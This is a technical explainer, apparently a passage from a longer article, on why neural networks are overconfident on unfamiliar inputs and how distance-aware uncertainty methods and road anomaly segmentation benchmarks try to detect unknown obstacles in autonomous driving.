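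### Why scaling an input raises confidence

A neural network works in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants called biases, and passes the results through a simple function. In many image networks this function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each ReLU unit is therefore either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the raw score for class *k* is a linear function of the input *x*:

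*z_k = v_k · x + a_k*

The weights *v_k* and the constant *a_k* change only when a unit switches. The possible inputs thus fall into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and each region has its own weights and constants. The theorem follows from multiplying an input by a growing scale *s*:

1. As *s* grows, the input moves outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line between two points of a region never leaves it. The moving input therefore cannot leave a region and return to it later.
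2. Because the number of regions is finite, the input eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, the weights and constants stay the same.
3. In this last region, the score of class *k* is *s* (*v_k · x*) + *a_k*. The gap between two classes grows in proportion to *s*, and the constants matter less and less.
4. The softmax turns these growing gaps into probabilities, so the share of the leading class approaches 100%.

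Suppose there are two classes and the gap between their scores is 0.5 × *s*, where *s* is the scale. The confidence in the higher-scoring class is then 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5 *s*)), which is 0.62 at scale 1, 0.993 at scale 10 and 0.99995 at scale 20.

A constant in the gap can change the predicted label as the scale grows. If the gap is 0.5 × *s* − 3, the network predicts the second class with 92% confidence at scale 1, but the first class with 99.9% confidence at scale 20. High confidence at a large scale is therefore not evidence that the original label was right.

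The theorem covers networks with ReLU units or a close variant, leaky ReLU, including those with the usual convolutional, residual and pooling layers. It requires that no two classes have identical weights in any region, because if two such classes had the highest scores, neither would pull further ahead as the input moved away from the training data. Hein and colleagues consider identical weights hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. The theorem holds for "almost any" input because two classes may tie exactly in a few directions, but a randomly chosen direction has zero probability of being one of them.

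Neither rejecting low-confidence outputs nor temperature scaling solves the problem. If temperature scaling divides all scores by 2, the network in the example still reaches 99.995% confidence, but at scale 40 instead of 20.

Other activation functions can behave differently. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) argues that networks with sigmoid or tanh units, which flatten out for large inputs, converge to a constant output, though that output can still be confident. Many newer networks use GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. In *Exactness at Inference* (2026), Rocha, Dutra and colleagues trained 15 small GELU networks to reproduce the curve *x*² between −3 and 3. Outside that range, the outputs of 14 networks grew without limit on both sides. These networks predicted numbers instead of classes, so the experiment does not extend the theorem to GELU classifiers,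 but it shows that a smooth activation function does not by itself stop outputs from growing.

### Drift towards a constant output

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied changes in what an input contains in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They compared each network's output with the best constant output, the single answer that would give the lowest average training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier, this is the share of each class in the training data, so with ten equally common classes it is 10% for each.

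They trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on different kinds of inputs. Networks trained on photographs were tested on sketches and artistic renditions of the same classes, and a network trained on product pictures of furniture was tested on clip art. Other tests used corrupted photographs, new subclasses of familiar animals and objects, skin images from other countries, blurred faces, and Amazon reviews by different customers. To measure how unusual each test set was, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The more easily the classifier could do this, the closer the networks' outputs tended to be to the constant. The trend held for image and text networks and for three loss functions.

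In the proposed mechanism, the weights of a trained layer respond mainly to a limited set of patterns in the training data. An unusual input produces features that fit these patterns poorly, so the signal shrinks through the later layers. Eventually the biases, which do not depend on the input, determine most of the output. Kang and colleagues measured this shrinkage in networks for handwritten digits and small photographs, and in a larger network trained on ImageNet. In the smaller networks, they also found that the biases alone produced almost the best constant output. They proved parts of the mechanism, but only for simplified networks.

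There were exceptions. Digits altered to fool a network produced larger features than ordinary digits, and outputs further from the constant. When a network estimated people's ages from photographs of their faces, its outputs moved towards the constant if the images were blurred, but away from it if impulse noise had corrupted scattered pixels. It estimated higher ages for noisier images, and Kang and colleagues suggest that it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. An unfamiliar object on the road could cause a similar error if its surface resembled asphalt, because it would strongly activate the features that a driving network uses to recognize road.

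The drift is also only an average tendency, and it can be far from complete. In the earlier results of Hein and colleagues, one network was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Its mean confidence was 94.9% on new photographs of those classes, 80.0% on pictures of house numbers and 73.8% on pictures of classrooms. Confidence fell on the unfamiliar images, as Kang and colleagues would predict, but stayed far above the 10% confidence of the constant output.

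Even a network whose output drifts all the way to a constant is safe only if that constant leads to a cautious action. Kang and colleagues showed this with a task that gave one point for a correct label, took away four for a wrong one, and gave zero for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same label earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points on average, which is worse than abstaining. A network trained to predict these points therefore drifted towards abstaining on unusual images. An ordinary classifier could also abstain but almost never did, because the correct label was always the best choice in training.

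A segmentation network usually cannot abstain. Suppose 35% of its training pixels are road, more than any other class. If the output for an unknown obstacle drifts all the way to the constant, the network labels the obstacle "road" with 35% confidence. The low confidence would be a useful warning, but the label is still implausible. A path predictor that outputs only one position may give no warning. Rocha and colleagues point out that a constant in the middle of the usual range looks less suspicious than an output that grows without limit.

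### How both results can hold

Hein and colleagues multiply the same input by ever larger numbers. Kang and colleagues instead change the input's content while mostly keeping its values within the usual range, and they explicitly limit the size of the inputs in their theoretical analysis.

Both effects can occur in the same network. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies every raw score by the same number. Suppose the raw scores of two classes differ by only 0.01 for an unusual image, the weak signal that Kang and colleagues describe. The network's confidence is then 50.2%. Multiplying the image by 1,000 increases the difference to 10 and the confidence to 99.995%, as Hein and colleagues predict.

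Rocha and colleagues also conclude that each result is correct in its own setting. They argue that softmax outputs cannot diverge because they lie between 0 and 1, but this does not resolve the conflict, since the theorem describes such an output approaching 1. Their point about normalization is stronger, because layer normalization, which is common in transformers, divides a layer's values by their spread and so removes most of the effect of scaling. The proof does not cover networks that use it.

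### Designs that lower confidence with distance

Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function (RBF) networks, by contrast, have low confidence far from their training data. These networks score each class by adding up weighted similarities between the input and stored training examples. Each similarity is exp(−*γd*²), where *d* is the distance to the example and *γ* controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. Far from every example, all similarities are close to zero, so all classes receive nearly equal scores.

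The proof also gives a distance by which this must have happened. With ten classes, *γ* = 1, and weights that differ by no more than 20 in total between any two classes, every class has a probability between 9% and 11% if the nearest training example is at least 2.3 units away. But distances between raw pixels indicate little about what a picture shows, so a practical image classifier needs a deep network to extract features first.

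*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) combines the two ideas in a method called SNGP. It first derives the best output for a classifier that must prepare for the worst case on unfamiliar inputs. If *q* is the probability that an input is familiar, the classifier should give its usual prediction a weight of *q* and divide the remaining weight equally among the classes. With ten classes, a usual confidence of 95% and *q* = 0.1, the final confidence is 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 10%, or 18.5%.

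SNGP replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process rather than calculating *q* directly. A Gaussian process is a statistical model whose uncertainty increases as an input's features move away from those of the training examples. The similarity between two sets of features a distance *d* apart is exp(−*d*²/2), which falls from 0.61 at distance 1 to 0.01 at distance 3. To save computation, SNGP approximates these similarities with randomly chosen cosine functions. Cosines always lie between −1 and 1, so the raw scores are bounded and the third step of Hein and colleagues' proof does not hold for SNGP. But bounded scores can still be large, so this does not guarantee low confidence.

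The new output layer can recognize an unfamiliar object only if the earlier layers keep its features separate from familiar ones. If they give a mattress the same features as asphalt, the distance is zero and the mattress looks familiar. SNGP therefore uses spectral normalization, which limits how much a layer's weights can stretch any difference between two inputs. In a residual network, each block adds a correction to its input. If no correction can stretch a difference by more than a factor *a* below 1, then after *n* blocks

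*(1 − a)ⁿ d ≤ D ≤ (1 + a)ⁿ d*

where *d* is the distance between two inputs and *D* the distance between their features. *Developing Distance-Aware Physics-Constrained Probabilistic Frameworks for Industrial Prognostics* (2025) sets out this condition. With ten blocks and *a* = 0.1, the features keep at least 35% of the original distance. With *a* = 0.5, the guaranteed share is only 0.1%.

In practice, the limit on the weights can be set too high for the guarantee to hold. *probly* (2026), a software library for estimating uncertainty, sets it to 6 for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but the lower bound requires a factor below 1. Spectral normalization may still help at that setting, but only experiments can show whether it does.

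#### What these designs cost

SNGP adds little computation. Liu and colleagues report that it keeps the accuracy and speed of a single network and is competitive with a deep ensemble, which combines the outputs of several separately trained networks. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, describes the computation SNGP needs as close to one pass through one network. The implementation in *probly* draws 100 samples for each prediction, but only from the output layer, and the survey describes a formula that avoids sampling. The survey also notes that SNGP misses the uncertainty that appears when several networks fit the training data equally well but disagree elsewhere.

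*Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) describes a more recent method that adds an uncertainty estimate to a trained network without changing the network. The method records the network's internal activations during one pass over the training data. For a new input, the uncertainty increases as the input's activations move away from the recorded ones. The predictions stay the same, so the network loses no accuracy. But an obstacle that the network labels "road" also keeps that label, and the vehicle has to act on the uncertainty estimate.

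Proofs also exist for networks that estimate how densely the training examples fill the space of features. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a paper on predicting how cells respond to interventions, restates one for ReLU networks. As an input is scaled up, its features usually move away from the training examples and the estimated density falls to zero. This low density marks the input as unfamiliar, whereas an ordinary classifier would become overconfident. The proof requires conditions on the weights and the density estimate. Like the theorem of Hein and colleagues, it concerns inputs scaled without limit, so it does not guarantee a low density for an unusual image of ordinary brightness.

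#### Which distance to measure

The definition of distance also matters. Liu and colleagues use the average squared distance to the training examples, whereas *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (2025) uses the distance to the nearest one. Suppose half the training examples lie at −10 on a line and half at +10. The average squared distance is 100 at the empty midpoint but 200 at +10, so by this measure the midpoint is closer to the training data. The nearest-example distance avoids this problem, and so does the Gaussian process in SNGP, because its measure of similarity falls quickly with distance.

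Distance from the training data is only one source of uncertainty. A longer paper on SNGP, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), gives equal importance to distance from the decision boundary, where the network switches from one class to another. A blurred kerb may closely resemble the training data and still be hard to classify as road or pavement.

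Some distant inputs are still predictable. In a test by Rocha and colleagues, a model that had recovered the exact rule behind the data could determine the answers to 56.3% of distant queries, but distance-based measures marked these queries as the most uncertain. In a vehicle, such a measure could cause unnecessary caution in scenes the network handles correctly.

#### Tests of distance-aware methods

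*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 methods on tabular data for which the correct uncertainty can be calculated. A version of SNGP was one of the two best. Spectral normalization also improved four other methods that estimate uncertainty from a single network's features, but it did not help ensembles.

A further test shows the limits of relying on distance from the training data. The researchers trained the methods on white wines and tested whether their uncertainty scores could pick out red wines. They then repeated the test with red and white wines equally far from the training data. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen red wine received a higher score than a randomly chosen white one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

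| Method | All wines | Wines at matched distances |
|---|---|---|
| SNGP version | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Distance alone (Mahalanobis) | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| Classifier trained on both colours | 0.997 | 0.954 |

The last row shows that the matched wines still differed clearly. SNGP barely detected the difference because it no longer appeared as distance. The ensemble did somewhat better because its networks gave different predictions for the red wines. A road scene with familiar parts in an unusual arrangement might cause the same difficulty, but Wizgall and colleagues did not test images.

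Evidence from images is more encouraging but mixed. *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (2026) reports that SNGP was less confident on unusual biomedical images than an ordinary network. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) tested segmentation in a driving simulator as the sun moved from high in the sky to below the horizon. In its example images, the ordinary softmax was overconfident in the dark, while SNGP and similar methods marked more of the misclassified pixels as uncertain. But across the range of lighting changes, these single-network methods were worse calibrated, especially those that model the distribution of internal features. They may therefore be more useful for ranking pixels by risk than for estimating the probability of an error.

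### What remains open for camera images

Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, usually scaled to 0 and 1, so they cannot grow without limit, and Hein and colleagues state that their theorem does not directly apply to images. A network can still be highly confident within these limits, but the theorem does not show how common this is.

They tested this by multiplying the pixel values of random noise images until a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor needed was 1.5 for handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for house numbers. Most of the scaled images had values outside the permitted range, so the researchers moved those values to the nearest limit. The networks still had more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of the resulting images. Training on noise reduced this share to 3.4% for CIFAR-10 but only to 50.2% for house numbers. These results show that valid images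 can produce extreme confidence, but scaled noise looks nothing like a road, so the percentages are not error rates for unusual driving scenes.

Other inputs in a vehicle have less strict limits. A path predictor may receive positions and speeds well outside the range in its training data. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) applies the theorem to a similar input, the time until a future diagnosis. It reports that predictions reached their limiting behaviour only a few years beyond the observed data. The theorem can therefore matter in practice for inputs that are far from infinite.

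For camera images, the harder problem is that distance in pixels does not match difference in meaning. A mattress that covers 100 by 50 pixels occupies 0.25% of a two-megapixel image, while dusk changes almost every pixel. A familiar street at dusk can therefore be much further from the training data, in pixels, than the same street with a mattress on it. A distance-aware network needs features that place the mattress scene further away than the dusk scene, and spectral normalization cannot ensure that it learns them.

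## Unknown obstacles that a network labels as road

Semantic segmentation allows a direct test of the mattress problem, because a tester can mark every pixel of an unfamiliar object and examine the network's output there. Most networks in these tests were trained on Cityscapes, a set of street images from European cities. Its standard evaluation uses 19 classes, including road, pavement, vegetation, car and person. A lost crate fits none of them, but the network must still assign one to each of its pixels. The label depends partly on a pixel's surroundings, so "road" is a likely label for a small object with asphalt on all sides.

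In 2019, Blum, Sarlin and colleagues published *Fishyscapes*, the first public benchmark for this problem in urban driving. Their paper opens with the example of a dog in the street that a network labels as road with high confidence. A high anomaly score can signal to the vehicle that such a label is unreliable.

### How the benchmarks work

Blum and colleagues assembled three sets of test images. For Fishyscapes Static, they pasted objects that have no Cityscapes class, such as cows, sofas and aeroplanes, into Cityscapes street scenes. Fishyscapes Web also uses pasted objects, with new ones taken from the internet every three months. Fishyscapes Lost & Found contains real photographs of hazards, most of them small, in side streets, industrial areas and car parks.

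The Fishyscapes benchmark includes 30 Static and 100 Lost & Found images with public labels, and keeps another 1,000 and 275 hidden. If all the labels were public, a developer could train a detector to score well on these particular objects without making it better at noticing others. Objects pasted into images create a similar problem, because a detector may respond to traces of the editing. Comparing its scores on pasted and real objects helps to reveal this.

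*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) introduced a more varied benchmark because the original Lost & Found data contained only nine types of object. It has two tracks. The anomaly track has 100 test images from the web, each of a different scene, with 26 types of unfamiliar object anywhere in the picture. The obstacle track has 327 images, some taken at night or in snow, with 31 types of object on the road ahead. Researchers can download the images but not the labels, and they submit their predictions to the benchmark's server for scoring.

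The two tracks exist because an object can be out of place without being unfamiliar. Huang, Berrio and colleagues (2025), in *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*, contrast a lion in a driving lane, which belongs to an unfamiliar category, with a fallen tree, which belongs to the known class "vegetation" but blocks the road. The anomaly track counts only objects outside the 19 Cityscapes classes. The obstacle track counts anything on the drivable surface, which is closer to what matters for driving. However, Chan and colleagues chose unfamiliar obstacles for it, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps, so it hardly tests whether a system reports a familiar object in the wrong place.

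Both benchmarks compute average precision and FPR95 per pixel, so large objects count for more than small ones. Suppose a test set contains an overturned trailer of 10,000 pixels and ten bricks of 50 pixels each. A detector that finds the whole trailer but misses every brick still catches 95% of the unusual pixels.

SegmentMeIfYouCan therefore also scores objects, treating each connected patch of unusual pixels as one object. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the prediction and the object share divided by the total area they cover together. If one predicted patch covers two equally large obstacles side by side, the IoU is only about 0.5 for each, although the detector found both. Chan and colleagues' adjusted version, sIoU, ignores the part of the patch that lies on the other obstacle, so the result is close to 1. Another measure, the positive predictive value,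 is low if many predicted patches match no real object. The benchmark's averaged F1 score reflects both missed objects and false patches.

### Anomaly scores step by step

The simplest anomaly score is one minus the largest softmax value. If a network gives a pixel of the crate a 98% probability of being road, the score is 0.02. The maximum is about 0.95, which occurs when the network gives all 19 classes equal probability.

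Entropy uses all the probabilities:

*H = −Σ_k p(k) ln p(k)*

For the crate pixel, the road class contributes −0.98 × ln 0.98, or 0.02. The other 18 classes, each with a probability of 0.0011, together contribute 0.14. The entropy is about 0.16, compared with a maximum of ln 19, or 2.94, so the error goes unnoticed. A pixel on the kerb's edge that the network divides evenly between road and pavement has an entropy of 0.69. A threshold low enough to flag the crate would also flag the kerb and many other ordinary boundaries.

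The largest raw score, or max logit, retains information that the softmax discards, because the softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores. For example, an ordinary road pixel might have a raw score of 12 for road and 5.2 for every other class, while the crate pixel has 5 for road and −1.8 for every other class. The gap is 6.8 in both cases, so both pixels get 98% for road and the same entropy, but a threshold of 8 on the largest raw score separates them. This works only if unfamiliar objects produce lower raw scores. The weak features that Kang and colleagues measured on unusual inputs are a reason to expect this on average, but a particular crate may still score as high as asphalt.

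Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues (2022), in *RbA*, started from a different kind of network. Mask2Former proposes a fixed number of regions, such as 100, and classifies each region as a whole. Each region has a mask, with a value between 0 and 1 at every pixel, and a probability for every class. The score of class *k* at a pixel is the sum of the regions' votes:

*L_k = Σ_n P_n(k) M_n*

Here *P_n(k)* is the probability that region *n* belongs to class *k*, and *M_n* is the region's mask value at the pixel. A region with a 0.97 probability of being road and a mask value of 0.98 contributes a vote of 0.95 for road. Unlike softmax probabilities, the votes for a pixel do not have to add up to one, so all 19 classes can have votes close to zero if no region covers the crate.

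Nayal and colleagues found that most of the components that propose regions specialize in one class. When they disabled all but the specialist for a class, its accuracy hardly changed, except for rare classes such as trains, trucks and buses. The network therefore behaves roughly like a set of separate yes-or-no classifiers. Their anomaly score, RbA, is short for "rejected by all" and is high when every class has a weak vote:

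*RbA = −Σ_k tanh(L_k)*

The tanh function maps the positive votes to values between 0 and 1. The table uses invented votes to compare RbA with a score based only on the largest vote. In both score columns, the value closest to zero is the most anomalous.

| Pixel | Votes | Largest vote, negated | RbA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | Road 0.95 | −0.95 | −0.74 |
| Edge of the kerb | Road 0.5, pavement 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.92 |
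| Unclear background | Four classes at 0.2 | −0.20 | −0.79 |
| Crate | Road 0.3 | −0.30 | −0.29 |

Scoring by the largest vote ranks the unclear background as more anomalous than the crate, so any threshold that catches the crate also causes a false alarm. RbA adds up the weak votes that the background and the kerb receive, so the crate clearly stands out. But if the road region covers the crate and gives it a vote of 0.95, neither method can distinguish it from asphalt.

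### Early results and the move to masks

In 2019, Blum and colleagues found that softmax scores performed poorly on Fishyscapes Lost & Found. Average precision was 1.8% for the largest softmax value and 2.9% for entropy, against 0.3% for random guessing. At the threshold that caught 95% of obstacle pixels, both scores also flagged 44.8% of ordinary pixels (the FPR95). A network trained specially to express uncertainty had the best average precision, 34.3%, but its FPR95 was higher, at 47.4%. They concluded that no method was accurate enough for safety-critical use.

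Some methods also made ordinary segmentation worse. One improved the detection of unknown objects by adding a "void" class for everything outside the normal classes, which reduced the FPR95 on Lost & Found to 22.1%. But the network's mean IoU on the known Cityscapes classes fell from 80.3% to 70.4%.

One method tested on the Web images estimated how common the network's internal features for each pixel were in the training data. Its average precision was 78.9% on the images from March 2019 but only 41.9% on those from June, for which Blum and colleagues had blended the pasted objects into the scene more carefully. The objects had also changed, but some of the March score probably came from detecting signs of editing rather than unfamiliar objects.

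Mask-based networks score much better. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) compares old and new methods on the public Lost & Found images and on RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 images with animals, rocks and other obstacles. All values in the table are percentages.

| Method | Lost & Found: average precision | Lost & Found: FPR95 | RoadAnomaly: average precision | RoadAnomaly: FPR95 |
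|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax value | 6.0 | 45.6 | 20.6 | 68.4 |
| Largest raw score | 18.8 | 38.1 | 24.4 | 64.9 |
| RbA | 61.0 | 10.6 | 78.5 | 11.8 |
| RbA with training on outliers | 70.8 | 6.3 | 85.4 | 6.9 |
| Road polygons and CLIP | 75.0 | 11.2 | 75.6 | 28.9 |

The large improvement from the softmax to RbA comes only partly from the formula. Nayal and colleagues report that older anomaly scores also performed better on a mask-based network. The table therefore supports changing the network at least as much as changing the score.

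### Road geometry and language against false alarms

The method in the last row of the table is based on the idea that a gap in the road surface is probably an object. Yan and Elger trace the outline of the region that Mask2Former labels as road and fill it in. Any part of the filled shape that Mask2Former did not label as road is a gap.

A gap may also be an ordinary car, so the method passes that part of the image to CLIP, a network trained on 400 million image-text pairs to measure how well a description fits an image. CLIP compares the gap with descriptions of the 19 known classes and, in the version shown in the table, with a few broad descriptions of unexpected objects. If no known class reaches 80%, the method gives the gap an anomaly score of 0.99. The rest of the image keeps its score from Maskomaly, an earlier mask-based method. The method requires no further training.

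Checking for gaps resembles a plausibility check, but it works only if the network leaves a gap. If Mask2Former labels the entire crate as road, CLIP has no gap to examine, and only the Maskomaly score can still reveal the error. An object at the side of the road may also be missed, because it might only dent the road's outline instead of leaving a hole.

On Lost & Found, which has small obstacles, the method raised average precision from Maskomaly's 17.2% to 67.4% without the broad descriptions and to 75.0% with them. It also reduced the FPR95 from 35.7% to 11.2%. On the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, the FPR95 fell from 2.8% to 0.4%. On the anomaly track, where objects can appear anywhere, average precision dropped slightly, from 94.1% to 92.8%. Road geometry therefore seems to help mainly with small objects on the road, which are also the ones a network most easily labels as road.

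*Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses language to aim to reduce false alarms in the background. Existing anomaly scores often flag clouds or oddly coloured trees, even though sky and vegetation are known classes. The method, VL-Anomaly, trains an extra module to bring the features of each pixel and region close to CLIP's representation of the correct class name. An unusual cloud should still match "sky", while a deer should match none of the 19 class names. The final score is a weighted combination of the segmentation network's confidence (0.7), the match between local features and class names (0.2), and the match between the whole image and class names (0.1).

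On the anomaly track, VL-Anomaly reduced the FPR95 of the method it builds on, Mask2Anomaly, from 14.6% to 3.5%. On Lost & Found, it raised average precision from 46.0% to 69.5%, but it also raised FPR95 from 4.4% to 8.4%. Both can rise because average precision improves when the most suspicious pixels are real obstacles, whereas FPR95 measures false alarms at a threshold low enough to catch 95% of obstacle pixels. VL-Anomaly gives fewer false alarms than Mask2Anomaly at a strict threshold but more at this low one, so the older method would be better on the Lost & Found images for a vehicle that must not miss obstacles.

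The object-level scores also hardly changed, with the averaged F1 score rising from 48.6% to 48.7% on the anomaly track and from 69.8% to 70.1% on the obstacle track. Much of the pixel-level improvement may therefore be in the sky and trees, where false alarms matter less to a vehicle than on the road. He and colleagues set the three weights by hand using several datasets, which may make the results somewhat optimistic. The full method processes 6.7 images per second on a desktop graphics card, so a car at 50 km/h travels about two metres between images.

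Small differences between these methods' scores mean little. The public parts of the benchmarks have only ten labelled images for the anomaly track and 30 for the obstacle track. Published figures for the same method also disagree. On the obstacle track, the average precision of the largest softmax value is 43.4% in Yan and Elger's comparison but 15.7% in He and colleagues' comparison. For Mask2Anomaly on Lost & Found, the two papers give 69.4% and 46.0%. He and colleagues ran their own version and left out one stage of its training, which may explain part of that gap.

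The choice of measure can change a ranking too. *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* (2024) reports that its method, ContMAV, ranked first on the hidden SegmentMeIfYouCan test for FPR95, positive predictive value and mean F1, but fourth for average precision and sixth for sIoU. A method that does well on clear images of German streets may also not do well in heavy rain. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) argues that existing benchmarks lack sufficiently varied weather, traffic and objects, and introduces the ComsAmy benchmark to fill this gap.

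### Unknown objects in lidar data

Lidar could help because it can detect that a crate rises above the road, whatever the crate's colour. *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) describes STU, a 2025 dataset, as one of the first real-world sets for finding unknown objects in lidar scans. STU contains 9,982 scans, all from clear days. In scenes with unknown objects, it does not record the classes of the known objects.

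DriveOSS has 12,661 scans with matching images from six cameras, and includes scenes at night and in rain and snow. An object counts as unknown if it is outside the 19 known classes and on or right next to the drivable surface. Examples include cardboard boxes, office chairs, ladders and shopping carts. The researchers came across some of these objects while driving and placed others on or beside the road. They trained the networks only on scans without such objects.

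No method came close to being usable. LIDO, a method designed for lidar, had the lowest FPR95, 32.7%, but its average precision was only 4.4%. RbA on a mask-based lidar network had the best average precision, 12.6%, but its FPR95 was 100%. It gave some unknown points high anomaly scores but gave others scores so low that a threshold catching 95% of the unknown points also flagged every normal point.

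Yan and colleagues then tested complete systems that label each point as one of the known classes or as unknown. They set each system's threshold to catch 95% of the unknown points in separate validation scans. LIDO again had the highest IoU for unknown objects, at 1.07%. The overlap is so low because the test scans contain only about 300 unknown points each on average. If a scan also has 100,000 normal points, an FPR95 of 32.7% means roughly 32,700 false alarms and fewer than 300 correct detections, for an IoU of about 0.9%. The false alarms also replace correct labels, and LIDO's mean IoU for known classes fell from 41.0% without the threshold to 23.0% with it.

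How well an anomaly score separated unknown points from known ones also depended heavily on the network. A random unknown point had a higher softmax-based score than a random known point 79% of the time with one network, but 26% of the time with another, which is worse than guessing. For RbA, the figure ranged from 45% to 90%. A developer therefore cannot assume that a score that did well in published results will work with a different network.

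In one network, adding camera images raised the mean IoU for known classes by 13.5 percentage points on familiar types of scene, but made all five anomaly scores worse at separating known from unknown points. Yan and colleagues suggest that features that help a network recognize known classes do not necessarily separate those classes from unknown objects.

### How many pixels a system must give up

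A system can also make fewer ordinary errors by refusing to label pixels with high anomaly scores. In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2023) used risk-coverage curves to measure the trade-off between the error rate and the share of pixels labelled. They tested three networks trained on Cityscapes: PSPNet and two versions of DeepLab, a larger one based on ResNet and a smaller one based on MobileNet. The test images were new ones from Cityscapes and images from KITTI-360 (Karlsruhe, Germany), A2D2 (southern Germany) and BDD100K (the United States and Israel).

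Their anomaly score is the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much values normally vary and how they vary together. For each class, they collected the network's output probabilities for up to a million correctly labelled training pixels and calculated the mean and spread. A new pixel's score is the distance between its output probabilities and the mean for its predicted class. For example, if correctly labelled road pixels almost always have a car probability below 1%, a pixel labelled as road with a car probability of 10% is far from the mean.

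Henriksson and colleagues define risk as one minus the IoU. Their two example requirements are that the risk is at most 15% and that the network labels at least half of the pixels. The table shows the share of pixels that each network could still label at 15% risk. For the larger DeepLab, it also gives the risk before any rejection.

| Test images | Larger DeepLab: risk before rejection | Larger DeepLab: pixels kept | PSPNet: pixels kept | Smaller DeepLab: pixels kept |
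|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, new cities | 19% | 98.7% | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| KITTI-360 validation set | 25% | 93.5% | 86.2% | 46.4% |
| A2D2 | 31% | 42.7% | 0.3% | 0.01% |
| BDD100K, United States | 43% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 43% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.01% |

On KITTI-360, the larger DeepLab reduces its risk from 25% to 15% by rejecting only about 6% of the pixels. On BDD100K, no network meets the requirements, and the larger DeepLab's risk is still 28.6% even when it rejects half of the pixels. PSPNet was the most accurate network on the new Cityscapes images but kept almost no pixels on A2D2, so accuracy on familiar images is a poor guide to choosing a network for unfamiliar ones.

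On several datasets, PSPNet's risk rose as the threshold became stricter, because the method removed more correct pixels than wrong ones. A developer who tightened such a threshold to make a vehicle safer would make the remaining labels less reliable.

The results are partly too optimistic because Henriksson and colleagues chose the thresholds separately for each image, which they say is impractical in a moving vehicle. The results are also partly too pessimistic. A2D2 divides some classes more finely than Cityscapes does, so a few apparent errors may only be differences in labelling. BDD100K also includes images from cameras that do not point straight ahead, which a manufacturer with a fixed camera would not have to handle.

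The study concerns unfamiliar places and cameras. Its method would be less useful for an unknown obstacle such as a crate, because the distance depends only on the network's output probabilities. If the network's output is the same for the crate as for ordinary asphalt, with a 98% probability of road, the distance is also the same and the system keeps the wrong label.

### False alarms on an ordinary drive

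Benchmarks give little indication of how many false alarms a driver or passenger would experience, because almost every image on the road is ordinary, while every image in the anomaly track contains an unusual object. Blum and colleagues also removed the Lost & Found images that had no such object.

Suppose one frame in 1,000 contains an unusual object, and a detector raises an alarm for 95% of those frames and 5% of the ordinary ones. In 100,000 frames, it raises 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so only about 2% of its alarms are correct. At ten frames per second, it raises a false alarm about every two seconds. For half of its alarms to be correct, its false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

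These are rates for whole frames, and a low rate for pixels does not guarantee a low rate for frames. At its best FPR95, 0.4%, the polygon method still falsely flags 4,000 of every million ordinary pixels. If these pixels are scattered, a system can filter them out by ignoring tiny patches, although it may then also ignore a distant brick. If they form a single patch in the middle of the lane, the vehicle has to treat it as an obstacle.

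An alarm that is right 2% of the time cannot justify hard braking, which creates its own danger. But an unusual object is 19 times as likely after an alarm as in an average frame, which could justify slowing down slightly or checking with another sensor. If a second detector has the same error rates and makes unrelated mistakes, about 27% of the alarms they both raise are right, but together they catch only 90% of the unusual frames.

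Detections with independent errors are hard to obtain. Running the same detector on the next camera frame adds little, because a patch of fresh asphalt that caused one false alarm will look almost the same a tenth of a second later. Lidar measures shape instead of colour, so its mistakes should differ more from a camera's. However, the DriveOSS results suggest that current lidar methods produce far too many false alarms for this role.

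## Choosing training data to reduce confident errors

An anomaly score can separate a crate from asphalt only if the network's outputs for the two differ. Developers can choose training data that encourages this difference. Outlier exposure trains a network to give uncertain predictions on images unrelated to its task, such as photographs of kitchens for a network that labels streets. If an unusual object belongs to a class already in the network's training data, such as an oversized lorry, developers can instead search their recordings for more examples or generate new ones.

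### Training a network to be unsure

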